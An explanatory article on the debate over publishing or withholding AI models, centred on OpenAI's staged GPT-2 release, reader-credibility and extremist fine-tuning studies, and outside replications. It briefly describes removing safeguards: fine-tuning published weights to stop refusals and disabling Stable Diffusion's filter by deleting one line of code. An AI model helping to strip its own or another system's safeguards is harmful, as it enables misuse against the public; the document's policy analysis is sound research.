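# Publishing or restricting AI models: the debate since GPT-2

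## What does it mean to publish, restrict or democratise an AI model?

People who build an artificial intelligence (AI) model have to decide how much of it to share. They can keep it secret, write a paper about it, let outsiders send it questions, or give away a complete copy. Until 2019, AI researchers generally expected one another to share. In February of that year OpenAI, an AI research laboratory, announced a language model named GPT-2 but held back the larger versions because it feared misuse. Researchers, companies and governments have argued ever since about when developers should publish a model, and about who gains power when they don't. Much of the argument uses words like "release", "open" and "democratise", which people use to mean different things.

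A language model is a program that estimates, for any stretch of text, how likely each possible next word is. GPT-2 does this with a Transformer, a design that Google researchers invented. A Transformer turns each word into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer calculates how much each earlier word affects the later ones and blends their numbers accordingly, so that "bank" ends up with different numbers after "river" than after "savings". The output of the last layer gives the probabilities for the next word. All these calculations depend on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. Training begins with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them towards values that would have predicted the real next word better. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports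 that GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights and was trained on text from 8 million web pages. To write an article, the program picks a word from its predictions, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

### Paper, code, data and weights

A project like this produces several things, each of which the developer can share or withhold, and some are much more useful to outsiders than others.

A paper explains the method and reports how well it worked. Someone who has only the paper must rebuild the experiment from that description, and often fails. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) cites an attempt to replicate 255 papers that succeeded for 63.5% of them. The rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not answer. Pineau and colleagues warn that some of that gap may arise because confident authors are more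 willing to help, but papers evidently leave out a good deal of working knowledge.

There are two kinds of model code. Inference code runs a finished model, and a competent programmer can write it from scratch. Training code builds the network and finds the weights. With training code, suitable data and enough compute (processing power), an outsider can produce a model that performs about as well as the original, though with different weights. For large models, compute is the hardest of these to obtain. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) cite an estimate of at least $4.6 million to train GPT-3, the 2020 successor to GPT-2.

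Publishing the training data lets outsiders check what went into the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a researcher has to compare a model with its data to learn whether it amplifies a prejudice or merely repeats it. Researchers can also check whether the data already contained a test's questions, which would inflate the model's score.

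Anyone who has a model's weights, knows its architecture (the layout of its network) and owns enough hardware can run it straight away, without paying to train it. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to change what it does, for instance to make it better at legal Dutch or to stop it refusing dangerous requests. Users can remove some safeguards without any training. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI published in 2022, had a safety filter that was separate from the model itself, so a user could disable it by deleting a single line of inference code, according to Seger and colleagues.

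When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published a paper, the code for generating text and a much smaller model, but withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights.

### From secrecy to download

Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, arranged the options in six ordered levels in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Solaiman placed each system by how its developer first released it.

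| Level | What outsiders get | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with chosen samples | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system step by step, with time between steps to study the effects | GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | A website or chat window; the model stays on the developer's servers | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
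| Cloud or API | An interface through which their own software can send requests, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other part | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Everything, including training data and code | GPT-J, BLOOM |

API stands for application programming interface. A developer can also gate several of these levels, admitting only people it has approved. Solaiman considers gates on downloads unreliable because an approved researcher can pass the files to a colleague.

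The staged level fits awkwardly in the list because it describes a timetable, while the others describe what a user can do on a given day. GPT-2 itself ended up downloadable. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues treat change over time as a separate question. In most of the disputes since 2019, the important distinction is between sending requests to a model and holding its weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) bases its definitions on this distinction. It defines a closed model as one that takes in text and returns text by a hidden procedure, which may involve several models and filters. An open-weight model comes with its complete weights, a full account of its architecture and enough code to run it, so a researcher can see the probability of every possible next word, not only the word the program picked.

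People who are allowed to download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated the hardware needed for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 405 gigabytes of memory. They based their estimate on Nvidia's H100 graphics processor, which has 80 gigabytes of memory and cost about $25,000. They calculated that the model needed at least eight of these, which would cost $200,000, excluding the servers. At the original two bytes per weight, with room for the longest inputs, it needed twelve processors, costing $300,000. DeepSeek v3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needed about $256,000 of hardware. Renting machines by the hour avoids the upfront cost, and the smallest versions of DeepSeek's models run on a personal computer. Even so, a hobbyist in early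 2025 could more easily use a closed model with a free chat window than the largest published models.

### No recall, and no view of the users

A developer that publishes weights cannot take them back. It can remove the file from its own site and ask other distributors to do the same, but people can keep using and sharing the copies they have already downloaded, Kapoor and colleagues explain. The same is true of weights that leak. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers case by case, and a week later somebody had leaked them onto the internet, as Seger and colleagues recount. Stability AI planned to run Stable Diffusion on its own servers for a while before publishing it, but the model leaked on the twelfth day, according to Solaiman.

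The developer also cannot make anyone switch to a corrected version, and people who want to exploit the flaw have good reason to keep the old one. The simplest argument for waiting is that a developer can still publish a model it has withheld but cannot take back one it has published. How much weight this argument deserves depends on how harmful the model is and how soon another group would build an equivalent, and the argument doesn't settle either question.

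For a related reason, developers usually cannot monitor how people use published models. Requests to an API pass through the developer's computers, where staff or software can record them, refuse them or close the customer's account. If a customer wants to fine-tune the model, the developer can read the dataset first. Published weights run on someone else's hardware, such as a laptop or a rented cloud server, and by default the developer receives no information about their use. Kapoor and colleagues describe a partial exception, which is that companies specialising in hosting published models know which model each customer runs and could agree to watch for abuse. Nobody can monitor a person who runs the model at home in this way. The same privacy lets a hospital use a model without sending patient records to anyone, so it has benefits as well as risks.

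A model's licence can forbid certain uses, but the developer can only act on breaches it discovers, and people who intend serious harm are unlikely to worry about the terms.

### Open-weight is not the same as open-source

Newspapers and companies often call any downloadable model "open-source". The term comes from software, where it has had a definition with ten criteria since 1998. Under it, anyone may read, change and redistribute the source code, and the licence may not discriminate against particular people or fields of work. Meta described Llama 2, which it published in July 2023, as open-source, but the model did not meet this definition. Its licence barred commercial use by developers with more than 700 million monthly users and forbade using the model's output to train other language models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the software definition, called the label misleading.

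AI raises a further problem that software did not, because weights are not useful as source code: nobody can read 405 billion numbers and see how the developer arrived at them. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* therefore requires that open-source weights come with the code that produced them and with information about the data. It does not always require the data themselves, and *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reports that this concession is still disputed. That paper's own category of "fully open source AI" includes the complete training data. The OSPO Alliance (2025), an association for organisations' open-source offices, presented Pythia and OLMo as examples of open-source AI and Llama and Mixtral as models that do not comply.

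A permissive licence is not enough to make a model fully open either. OpenAI released the weights of its GPT-OSS models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence, but *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* still classes them as only partially open. "Open-weight" is the safer term for a model whose weights anyone may download, whatever else its developer withholds. Older papers may use "open-source" more broadly. Seger and colleagues, for example, deliberately apply it to any model that is free to download because, they argue, licence terms make little difference to the risk.

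### What researchers expected before 2019

Toby Shevlane interviewed members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021 for his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*. He describes two customs that went together. Researchers published papers at conferences, where the ideas became common property and the authors could claim a citation but no control over later use. They were also expected to upload the accompanying code to a public site such as GitHub, along with the finished model if training was too expensive for others to repeat.

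Researchers shared code and models for scientific reasons. Code was the equivalent of a biologist's lab notebook, and the most exact description of a model was the model itself, which others could test and build on. Shevlane knew of no attempt before 2019 to change these customs to account for the risk to society.

Researchers often fell short of this. *State of the Art* (Gundersen and Kjensmo, 2018) examined which details of method, data and experiment were documented in 400 papers from two long-running AI conferences. No paper documented everything, and on average the papers documented between 20% and 30% of the details in each group. MIT Technology Review's *Researchers are struggling to replicate AI studies* (2018), reporting on what appears to be the same sample, said that 6% of the papers came with code and a third with data. Google and Facebook kept some datasets private throughout.

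Practice at NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, was closer to the ideal. Pineau and colleagues' report on its reproducibility programme found that fewer than half of accepted papers came with code in 2018. The share rose to 74.4% in 2019, after the organisers began to request code without requiring it. The two sets of figures cover different conferences and do not form a trend, but they show that researchers were expected to publish their code and that many did not. The most common objections to the NeurIPS policy concerned confidential data, proprietary software, the cost of rerunning large experiments, and the danger that people would copy mistakes along with the code, rather than misuse.

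The big companies had meanwhile published some of their best language models. In *AI Democratization in the Era of GPT-3* (The Gradient, 2020), Georgia Tech computer scientist Mark Riedl recalled that outsiders could download models such as Google's BERT and run them on a single machine with one graphics processor. He worried that by offering GPT-3 only through an API, OpenAI became a gatekeeper that could cut off anyone's access.

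### Four things that "democratise" can mean

Riedl called this a threat to the democratisation of AI, by which he meant that everyone should be able to create AI systems. Others use the word differently, and many do not say what they mean by it. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined machine-learning papers that used the word and found that 75% gave no goal for democratisation. In the rest, the goal was mostly wider access and use.

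Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, sorted the usages into four:

- **Use.** More people can operate AI tools, because the tools are cheap and easy to work with. Microsoft meant this when it promised to put AI into every application.
- **Development.** More people can help to design, adapt and test AI systems. Publishing weights helps, and so do training courses and access to compute.
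- **Profits.** The money that AI earns reaches more people, through taxes, for instance, or through a "windfall clause", under which a company promises to give part of its profits away once they pass a set share of world output, such as 1%.
- **Governance.** More people have a say in decisions about AI, including whether a company should publish a model at all.

These aims can conflict. If a representative assembly restricted a drug-design tool because it could too easily be used to design poisons, the decision would be democratic but would reduce both use and development. The medicines could still reach everyone if a few licensed laboratories ran the tool on the public's behalf. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance comes first, because wider access is worth having only if the people it affects want it. They suggest that anyone who uses "democratise" to mean "make available to everyone"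 should say the latter instead.

Their ranking is persuasive in principle, but it needs an assembly, or something like one, to make the decisions. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) could cite only "initial steps", such as Meta's public consultation forums and a project in which the AI developer Anthropic let the public help write principles for a model.

Stable Diffusion shows that a model can be democratised in some senses but not in others. When Stability AI published the weights in 2022, more people could use the model, because it ran on an ordinary consumer graphics card, and more could develop it, because anyone who accepted the terms could alter it. Emad Mostaque, then the company's chief executive, argued that no "centralised, unelected entity" should control so powerful a technology. Yet the company itself made the decision to publish, and Seger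 and colleagues observe that in this argument Mostaque did not address who should make such a decision, or how.

Mostaque's view has some merit. The analysis by Kapoor and colleagues implies that publication did transfer one kind of control, since people who download a model can set their own limits on what it produces, while the owner of a closed model sets them for everyone. But only people with the necessary skill and hardware gained that control. Kapoor and colleagues also discuss misuses such as fake intimate pictures. A woman whose face a stranger put into one had no say in the model's release and no way to have it undone.

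## Why did OpenAI withhold the larger GPT-2 models, and what did it find?

For about a year before they announced GPT-2, OpenAI's staff had been discussing whether to publish less. In 2018 several of them helped write *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report whose other authors came largely from Oxford and Cambridge. The report argued that the same AI program can often do good or harm. One that looks for flaws in software, for example, can help the owner fix them or an intruder exploit them. The report also noted that researchers often reproduced new algorithms within days or weeks, and asked whether security concerns might sometimes justify delaying publication or not publishing at all. It left the question open, as Shevlane recounts in his thesis, for which he interviewed OpenAI's staff.

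Soon afterwards OpenAI adopted a Charter, a statement of its principles, in which it predicted that safety and security concerns would "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Shevlane found no other prominent AI laboratory making that argument in public at the time. A co-author of the report, who worked at OpenAI, told him that "talk is cheap" when it comes to publication customs and that acting on them is harder. GPT-2 gave OpenAI an opportunity to act.

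### Alarm at the samples

The fullest inside account comes from a senior member of OpenAI whom Shevlane calls Cameron. During 2018, staff shared the unfinished model with one another and asked whether they had built the written equivalent of deepfakes, which are fabricated images or videos of real people. Cameron remembered people telling him not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Another interviewee mentioned the misinformation on Facebook during the 2016 and 2018 elections.

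The model improved as training went on. Around December or January, Cameron used it to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He posted the results to colleagues and told them how many tries each had taken, so that nobody would think he had chosen only the best ones. His colleagues became much more worried.

OpenAI put a milder example in its announcement. Staff gave GPT-2 two sentences about scientists who had discovered English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and the program continued the story with a Dr Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz, a name and employer that suited the setting. But OpenAI said it had chosen its samples by hand and that a good one usually took a few tries. On subjects that were common in the training data, such as Brexit, about half of attempts were reasonable. Some of the failures were repetitive or described fires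 burning under water.

OpenAI listed four misuses it feared: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam or phishing (messages that trick people into revealing private information such as passwords). People were already doing all of this by hand, but OpenAI worried that a program would let them do more of it at lower cost.

At this point, the case for withholding the model rested mostly on staff's impressions of its output. They had little research on how people would use it. Cameron told Shevlane that, two months after the announcement, a colleague "successfully freaked me out" by pointing out how far they were from having enough evidence to make good decisions about release.

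OpenAI withheld the model partly because it feared misuse. Cameron said the decision was also "a symbolic thing", meant to show that a laboratory could depart from the usual practice, and a colleague whom Shevlane calls Robin agreed that there was "some symbolism" in it. They expected AI to improve quickly. Cameron argued that if researchers did not start changing their publishing habits while the idea still seemed like a joke, they would not be ready in five years, when it would be very important.

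This makes the decision harder to judge. The experiment could have been useful practice even if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. However, OpenAI also warned the public of a danger. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right, but people who later concluded that the danger was slight had a reason to pay less attention to the next warning.

OpenAI also wanted to speak before Google did. In January 2019 Google researchers published a blog post about Transformer-XL, a design related to the one behind GPT-2, and mentioned "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting potential applications. Cameron and his colleagues concluded that other companies would soon discuss the same ability, and that Google would not adopt an unusual release policy. He recalled thinking, "We should try and frame this." OpenAI also had reason to hurry because withholding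 GPT-2 would achieve little once someone else had put a similar model online.

### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It first called the policy a "staged release" in May. The table lists what OpenAI published, based on the timeline in its final report on the model, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019).

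| 2019 | Model published | Size as first announced | Published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | 117 million | The paper and the code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Samples from all four sizes, part of the training data and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | The first version of the report and a template agreement for sharing models |
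| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | A better detector and the final findings |

The two columns of sizes describe the same models. OpenAI's first parameter counts were too low, and by August it had corrected them. The "GPT-2 117M" in older articles is therefore the same model as the 124M in later ones.

OpenAI wanted to learn from each model before publishing the next. When it released the second, the 345M model, it listed the factors it had considered, including how easily people could get coherent text out of each size, how soon others were likely to publish an equivalent, how people were already using the smaller model and how much demand there was for good uses. It set no threshold for any of these factors and said it was still uncertain about some. It judged that many groups could already build something like the 345M model, which made withholding it less useful.

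By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and before November other researchers published models about as large as the largest version. OpenAI said in November that it had kept to its original plan anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release. But Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to publish the last model.

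### Readers and North Korean ships

OpenAI gave four outside groups access to the larger models before the public. Researchers at Cornell studied whether readers believed the text, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use it. A group at the University of Oregon worked on tests for prejudice in the output, and a group at the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could detect the generated text. The final report includes studies from Cornell and Middlebury.

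Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her colleague Miles McCain tested how credible readers found GPT-2 text that a person had selected, as a propagandist might. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Solaiman and colleagues also report results by model size. Kreps and McCain had each model continue a real *Times* article 20 times and kept the three or four most readable versions. Readers found the 355M model's stories credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger models the figure was about 75%, statistically similar to that for the real article. These percentages come from only a handful of texts, so they show how convincing GPT-2 could be with an editor's help rather than how convincing it usually was.

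In October, Kreps and McCain ran a follow-up study without anyone choosing the best stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of a *Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and other unwanted text. The researchers recruited 200 people per model through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, each on a scale from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

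The average score was 6.07 for the 355M model, 6.72 for the 774M model and 6.91 for the 1.5B model. The 355M model scored significantly lower than the other two. With 200 readers per model, the 0.19 difference between the two larger models was too small to rule out chance.

Many people who noticed mistakes explained them away because the story seemed plausible overall. One reader did object that a story had the United States and North Korea fighting two nuclear wars. Some suspected "fake news", but none wrote that they thought a machine had produced the story.

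Readers found the 1.5B model's stories only slightly more credible than the 774M model's (6.91 versus 6.72), which made OpenAI "more inclined" to publish the largest model. Anyone could already download the 774M model, so what mattered was how much more harm people could do with the 1.5B model. A propagandist would gain little from such a small increase in credibility.

This reasoning is sound but has weaknesses. OpenAI measured the increase from a baseline it had set itself by publishing the 774M model. Compared with the 355M model, the largest available before August, the final model scored 0.84 higher, a statistically significant difference. A developer that approves each release because it adds only a small increase can therefore allow a large increase overall.

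The average also matters less to a propagandist who can pick the best stories. Nineteen of the 200 readers gave the 1.5B model full marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774M model. Kreps and McCain presumed that a bigger survey would find a statistically significant difference between the two. The survey measured whether people believed a story about a ship, not whether a campaign of such stories would change anyone's vote.

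### Training on manifestos

The Middlebury researchers, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie, studied what extremists could do by fine-tuning GPT-2 on their own literature. They made four collections of text: manifestos of mass killers for white supremacism, speeches by Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi for jihadism, material such as 22 issues of the magazine *Green Anarchy* for anarchism, and works by Lenin, Mao and others for Marxism-Leninism.

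The researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-2 on each collection, then prompted it with "The greatest danger facing the world today is". They used the last sentence of the answer as the next prompt, repeated this three times and joined the results into one passage. They produced about 50 passages per model, compared the most distinctive words and used software to sort the passages by topic.

Each model used the vocabulary of its sources, and the passages mostly fell into separate groups by ideology. The white supremacist model strayed from its sources' views in several lines attacking Christianity, perhaps because one of the killers had described such arguments to rebut them. But the study showed that someone with a modest amount of text could make the general model produce propaganda for a particular cause.

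Word counts can show that a passage is about holy war, but not whether a potential recruit would find it persuasive or even coherent, so the analysis did not show that the propaganda would work. The researchers planned to ask experts and ordinary readers to judge the passages, and Solaiman and colleagues listed that survey as future work when OpenAI published the final model.

In its own research on detection, OpenAI fine-tuned another language model, RoBERTa, to tell GPT-2's writing from text on the web. The detector was right about 95% of the time, which OpenAI considered too low for it to work alone. If a website received a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that was 95% accurate on both kinds would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 written by people. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need to be between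 99.9% and 99.99% accurate.

### "No strong evidence of misuse"

One of OpenAI's November findings was that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Staff had looked for misuse by watching websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate movements, and by talking to security experts and to defence and intelligence officials.

Solaiman and colleagues divided the people who might misuse GPT-2 into three groups: those with few skills who might simply be curious, those who could program well enough to build a spam tool, and well-funded professionals such as hackers working for a state. In the forums they found some discussion of misuse, which had died down by mid-May. The people involved did not seem to know much about machine learning, and the researchers attributed their interest to news coverage. They found a few explicit plans for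 misuse, but nobody appeared to be writing the code to carry them out.

This is reasonable evidence about amateurs. If publishing the smaller models had allowed unskilled people to flood the internet with propaganda straight away, some of them would probably have boasted about it or asked for help in the places OpenAI was watching. The evidence suggests that this group posed a less immediate danger than OpenAI had thought in February, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded the same.

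Public forums provide poor evidence of misuse by professionals, who don't discuss their plans there. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out work by criminal groups or governments, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 or other language models. A successful operation would also be hard to recognise from its output, because both readers and software had trouble distinguishing generated text from human writing.

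OpenAI also could not learn from its monitoring what people would do with the 1.5B model, because it had not yet published it. There may have been no misuse because GPT-2 was never very dangerous, or because OpenAI had withheld the dangerous version. The later history of freely downloadable models is better evidence on that question than anything OpenAI could have observed in those nine months.

### Hype, reporters and four partners

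Many AI researchers objected to the announcement immediately. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported in August 2019 that some called it a publicity stunt and others said that withholding the model hurt scientists who could not afford to build their own. It noted that by then OpenAI had changed its non-profit status and raised $1 billion from Microsoft, which made suspicions of a commercial motive more credible.

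Shevlane points out that a laboratory in this position can hardly avoid accusations of hype. When it warns that its model can do something new and dangerous, it also claims to have done something new, which is the kind of credit researchers compete for. University researchers already felt that company laboratories were better at publicity and received more than their share of citations. Many also feared that exaggerated claims would lead to disappointment and then funding cuts, as had happened to AI before.

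OpenAI said in its announcement that it was unsure of the decision and that other groups could reproduce the model, which it would be unlikely to say in an advertisement. The staff Shevlane interviewed also described real alarm in private, before any publicity. They had an interest in being believed, and the symbolic motive meant that they did want attention. But their accounts of what they feared are specific and consistent, which suggests they wanted attention for a problem they believed in rather than one they had invented. The stronger criticism is that they raised the alarm before they had much evidence.

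Researchers were also annoyed that OpenAI had briefed a handful of journalists before the announcement, so reporters learned of the work before other scientists did. One researcher thought that OpenAI was right to withhold the model but had explained itself badly and to the wrong audience. When Shevlane asked who needed to take part in the debate, Robin said that AI researchers were key to deciding what to publish but were not necessarily the people who could solve misuse. If the public needed to become more sceptical of what it read, somebody had to tell it so, which justifies talking to reporters but not briefing them before other scientists.

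The complaint about access was more serious. OpenAI named only four partners, and everyone else had to wait for the public releases. Outside researchers were well placed to study the model's abilities and limits, and there were far more of them than OpenAI could employ. A team at the University of Washington applied for access and learned that it could use only a demonstration, without the weights or the largest model. The team decided to build its own model instead, so OpenAI's restrictions gave others a reason to make the kind of model it was trying to keep scarce.

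The partners had to accept strict terms. According to Solaiman and colleagues' summary, a partner had to report on its progress every four weeks and send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds. The partner's legal liability was unlimited, unlike OpenAI's.

Solaiman and colleagues defended the small number of partners by explaining that each agreement took detailed negotiation and that every additional partner increased the chance of a leak. Robin added that some important questions were outside the expertise of AI researchers, who had no idea, for instance, how somebody might use such a model to topple a government in East Africa. Those are good reasons to include social scientists and to be careful with the files, but they don't explain why more groups could not have used the model through OpenAI's computers,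 without receiving a copy. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that the process needed to handle more people, and suggested vetting researchers once and then letting them use several models on the same terms.

Another problem was that OpenAI chose who would assess its product. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report by Stanford researchers, proposed that a neutral board should decide who gets early access during a staged release. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access next time if they reported an unflattering result.

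### Was this the dangerous one?

Some critics doubted that GPT-2 was different enough from other models to deserve special treatment. Progress in AI usually comes in small steps spread over many papers, so it is hard to say which step makes a model dangerous. Shevlane calls this the identification problem.

One researcher made the point by joking that GPT-2 was "dangerous now" because its perplexity was 0.8 lower than the previous record. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word. A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. On a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored 17.48, compared with the previous record of 18.3.

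On LAMBADA, a test in which a program has to supply the last word of a passage, OpenAI reported that GPT-2 had reduced the perplexity from 99 to 8.6. But the share of words predicted correctly rose only from 59.23% to 63.24%. Scores like these cannot show whether a model has become dangerous, because a small improvement in prediction may or may not be what makes a page of text readable.

OpenAI's case rested on that readability. Cameron described the samples as a very significant advance on what earlier language models could do, and Shevlane agrees that GPT-2 was an unusually good candidate for staged release, since researchers were only just becoming able to generate text of this quality. He also identifies a drawback of concentrating on what was new. Language models can help a government sort and search its citizens' messages, for example, but Google's BERT, which anyone could already download,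 was about as good at such tasks. Withholding GPT-2 would have made little difference to surveillance, so OpenAI said little about surveillance and the debate was mostly about fake news.

### What the participants concluded

At the end of the nine months, Solaiman and colleagues favoured staged release but had no formula for it. They had found it difficult to weigh benefits against harms before publication. They had also been largely unable to find out how far other groups had got with their own versions, and a laboratory that does not know when its rivals will publish cannot tell how much time it will gain by delaying.

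Solaiman wrote in 2023 that staged release still had no standard timetable, and that substantial research on a model's effects on society takes weeks, months and sometimes years. OpenAI had left about three months between models, which was enough time for a survey of readers but not for Middlebury to finish its programme.

In 2020, Cameron still thought the field had to change. He told Shevlane that in two years it would look "really, really odd" that researchers had released everything as open source. He was partly right, since OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-3 and instead offered it through an API, a decision Robin described as a way of finishing what GPT-2 had begun. But in 2022, Meta and Stability AI were publishing the weights of large models.

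*GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a 2024 essay in which Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team in 2019 and later moved to Anthropic, looked back on the decision. Clark still believed that harms forecast by people who understood the technology well would eventually happen. But he thought that forecasters, himself included, had "a poor record" of predicting the timing, scale and severity of those harms, and he called using such forecasts to justify present policies a big problem.

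The 2019 evidence gave OpenAI good reason to think that people could use language models to write propaganda, which the Middlebury study confirmed, but much less reason to think that they would do so that year, with GPT-2, on a scale that mattered.

Clark had also become more cautious about government regulation of large models. He had supported it early on, but now warned that governments rarely give up a power once they have it. He still supported a recommendation from the original announcement that governments systematically monitor what AI systems can do, how they spread and how they affect society.

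## How long does withholding a model delay its spread?

Withholding the largest GPT-2 model could delay its spread only until someone outside OpenAI built an equivalent and put it online. Two students did that about six months after the announcement. Others could have done it sooner but decided against it, so the delay depended on how hard GPT-2 was to copy and on how many of the people able to copy it were willing to wait.

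### What a copyist needed

Copying GPT-2 required code, data, compute and the skill to combine them, and most of these were still obtainable when OpenAI withheld the model. OpenAI's paper described the method, and its published code defined the network's structure. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich who tried to copy the model, told Shevlane that this code was "basically 80% of what you need". He had to write the remaining code, which fed text to the network and trained it.

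OpenAI did not release its dataset, but it had gathered the text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and anyone could do the same. People trying to copy the model still lacked some details, because OpenAI had not explained exactly how it cleaned the text and had left out some of the training settings, such as how much to adjust the weights at each stage.

The skills needed to replicate the model were fairly common. An assistant professor at New York University told reporters that one person with enough compute could reproduce the results in a month or two. Leahy had never worked with a Transformer before and thought that most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have done what he did. Compute was the scarcest resource. Shevlane estimates that buying enough of it from a cloud provider would have cost $25,000 to $50,000.

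### Grover and the student in Munich

The University of Washington team that had failed to get the full GPT-2 from OpenAI started its own project in April 2019 and finished in late May. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes the result, a family of models named Grover. Grover's three sizes matched GPT-2's, at 124 million, 355 million and 1.5 billion weights. The team trained the models only on news articles, each labelled with its website, date, authors and headline, so a user could supply a headline and get an article to fit it. When Grover rewrote propaganda from real websites, readers rated its versions slightly more trustworthy than the originals (2.42 out of 3, compared with 2.19).

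Grover was better suited to generating fake news than GPT-2 was, yet its team released it more freely. The team published the training code, which OpenAI had withheld, and kept only the larger text-generating models off its public page, though researchers could get those by email. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that he searched for applicants' names on Google and that a university address helped. He thought withholding strong models was the greater danger, because researchers needed them to build detectors. He held back the largest model mainly to avoid annoying colleagues who disagreed, and the team published it in September, after other groups had released similar models.

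In June, Leahy announced that he had copied the 1.5-billion-parameter model and would publish it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He reported in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on the project. At the time he believed OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, and he told Shevlane that the air of danger around GPT-2 had made copying it "much cooler".

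OpenAI responded quickly, and Jack Clark and two of the model's builders talked to Leahy for an hour about how people might misuse it. Leahy was still inclined to publish. He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe. Shlegeris did not think that publishing this model would do much harm, but he worried that if researchers undercut a laboratory that delayed releasing a fairly harmless model, other laboratories would be less likely to delay releasing a dangerous one.

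Leahy changed his mind immediately. In a passage quoted in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, he wrote that researchers should not have to "fear repercussions or ridicule for delaying release".

His model was also poor. In his *Addendum*, Leahy gave its perplexity on the LAMBADA test as 109, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2, and suspected that it wrote worse text than OpenAI's smallest model. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI but had trained the model slightly differently. He had also mixed test material into the training data, which spoiled his early measurements. A propagandist would have gained little from the file, although Leahy thought someone might save compute by starting from it. A commenter on the forum LessWrong called his decision purely symbolic, and Leahy agreed.

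The episode shows that someone could follow the published method closely and still fail to copy the model. But the missing details may not have been a lasting obstacle. Leahy believed he had found the faults and could easily fix them, and Zellers thought Leahy needed perhaps another month and more data.

### Two students and a software company

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, succeeded in replicating GPT-2 in August. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes how they adapted Grover's code to train a general model like GPT-2, keeping most of Grover's settings. They published both the model and the dataset, which they rebuilt from Reddit links. Based on the test scores, Shevlane judges that their model was generally a little worse than the largest GPT-2 and better than the 774-million-parameter version, which OpenAI had released two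 days earlier. It was the first model of roughly GPT-2's full ability that anyone could download.

The students who built OpenGPT-2 had no previous experience of language modelling. They offered this as proof that OpenAI's policy could not work, since many people with worse intentions could also copy GPT-2. But the Grover team, which withheld its own best weights, had published code that made OpenGPT-2 much easier to build, and OpenAI had not given anyone such help.

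The software company Salesforce followed in September with CTRL, a model of 1.63 billion weights. A user could steer it with a short code at the start of the text, for example by asking for a product review with a one-star rating. In *CTRL* (2019), Salesforce's researchers argued that scientists' voluntary moratoriums had a poor record of controlling technologies with many uses. They took other precautions, including having experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies and outside groups together, review the plan before release. The researchers also tried to imagine future misuses, asked users to email them about how they were using the model, and attached a code of conduct that they admitted had no legal force.

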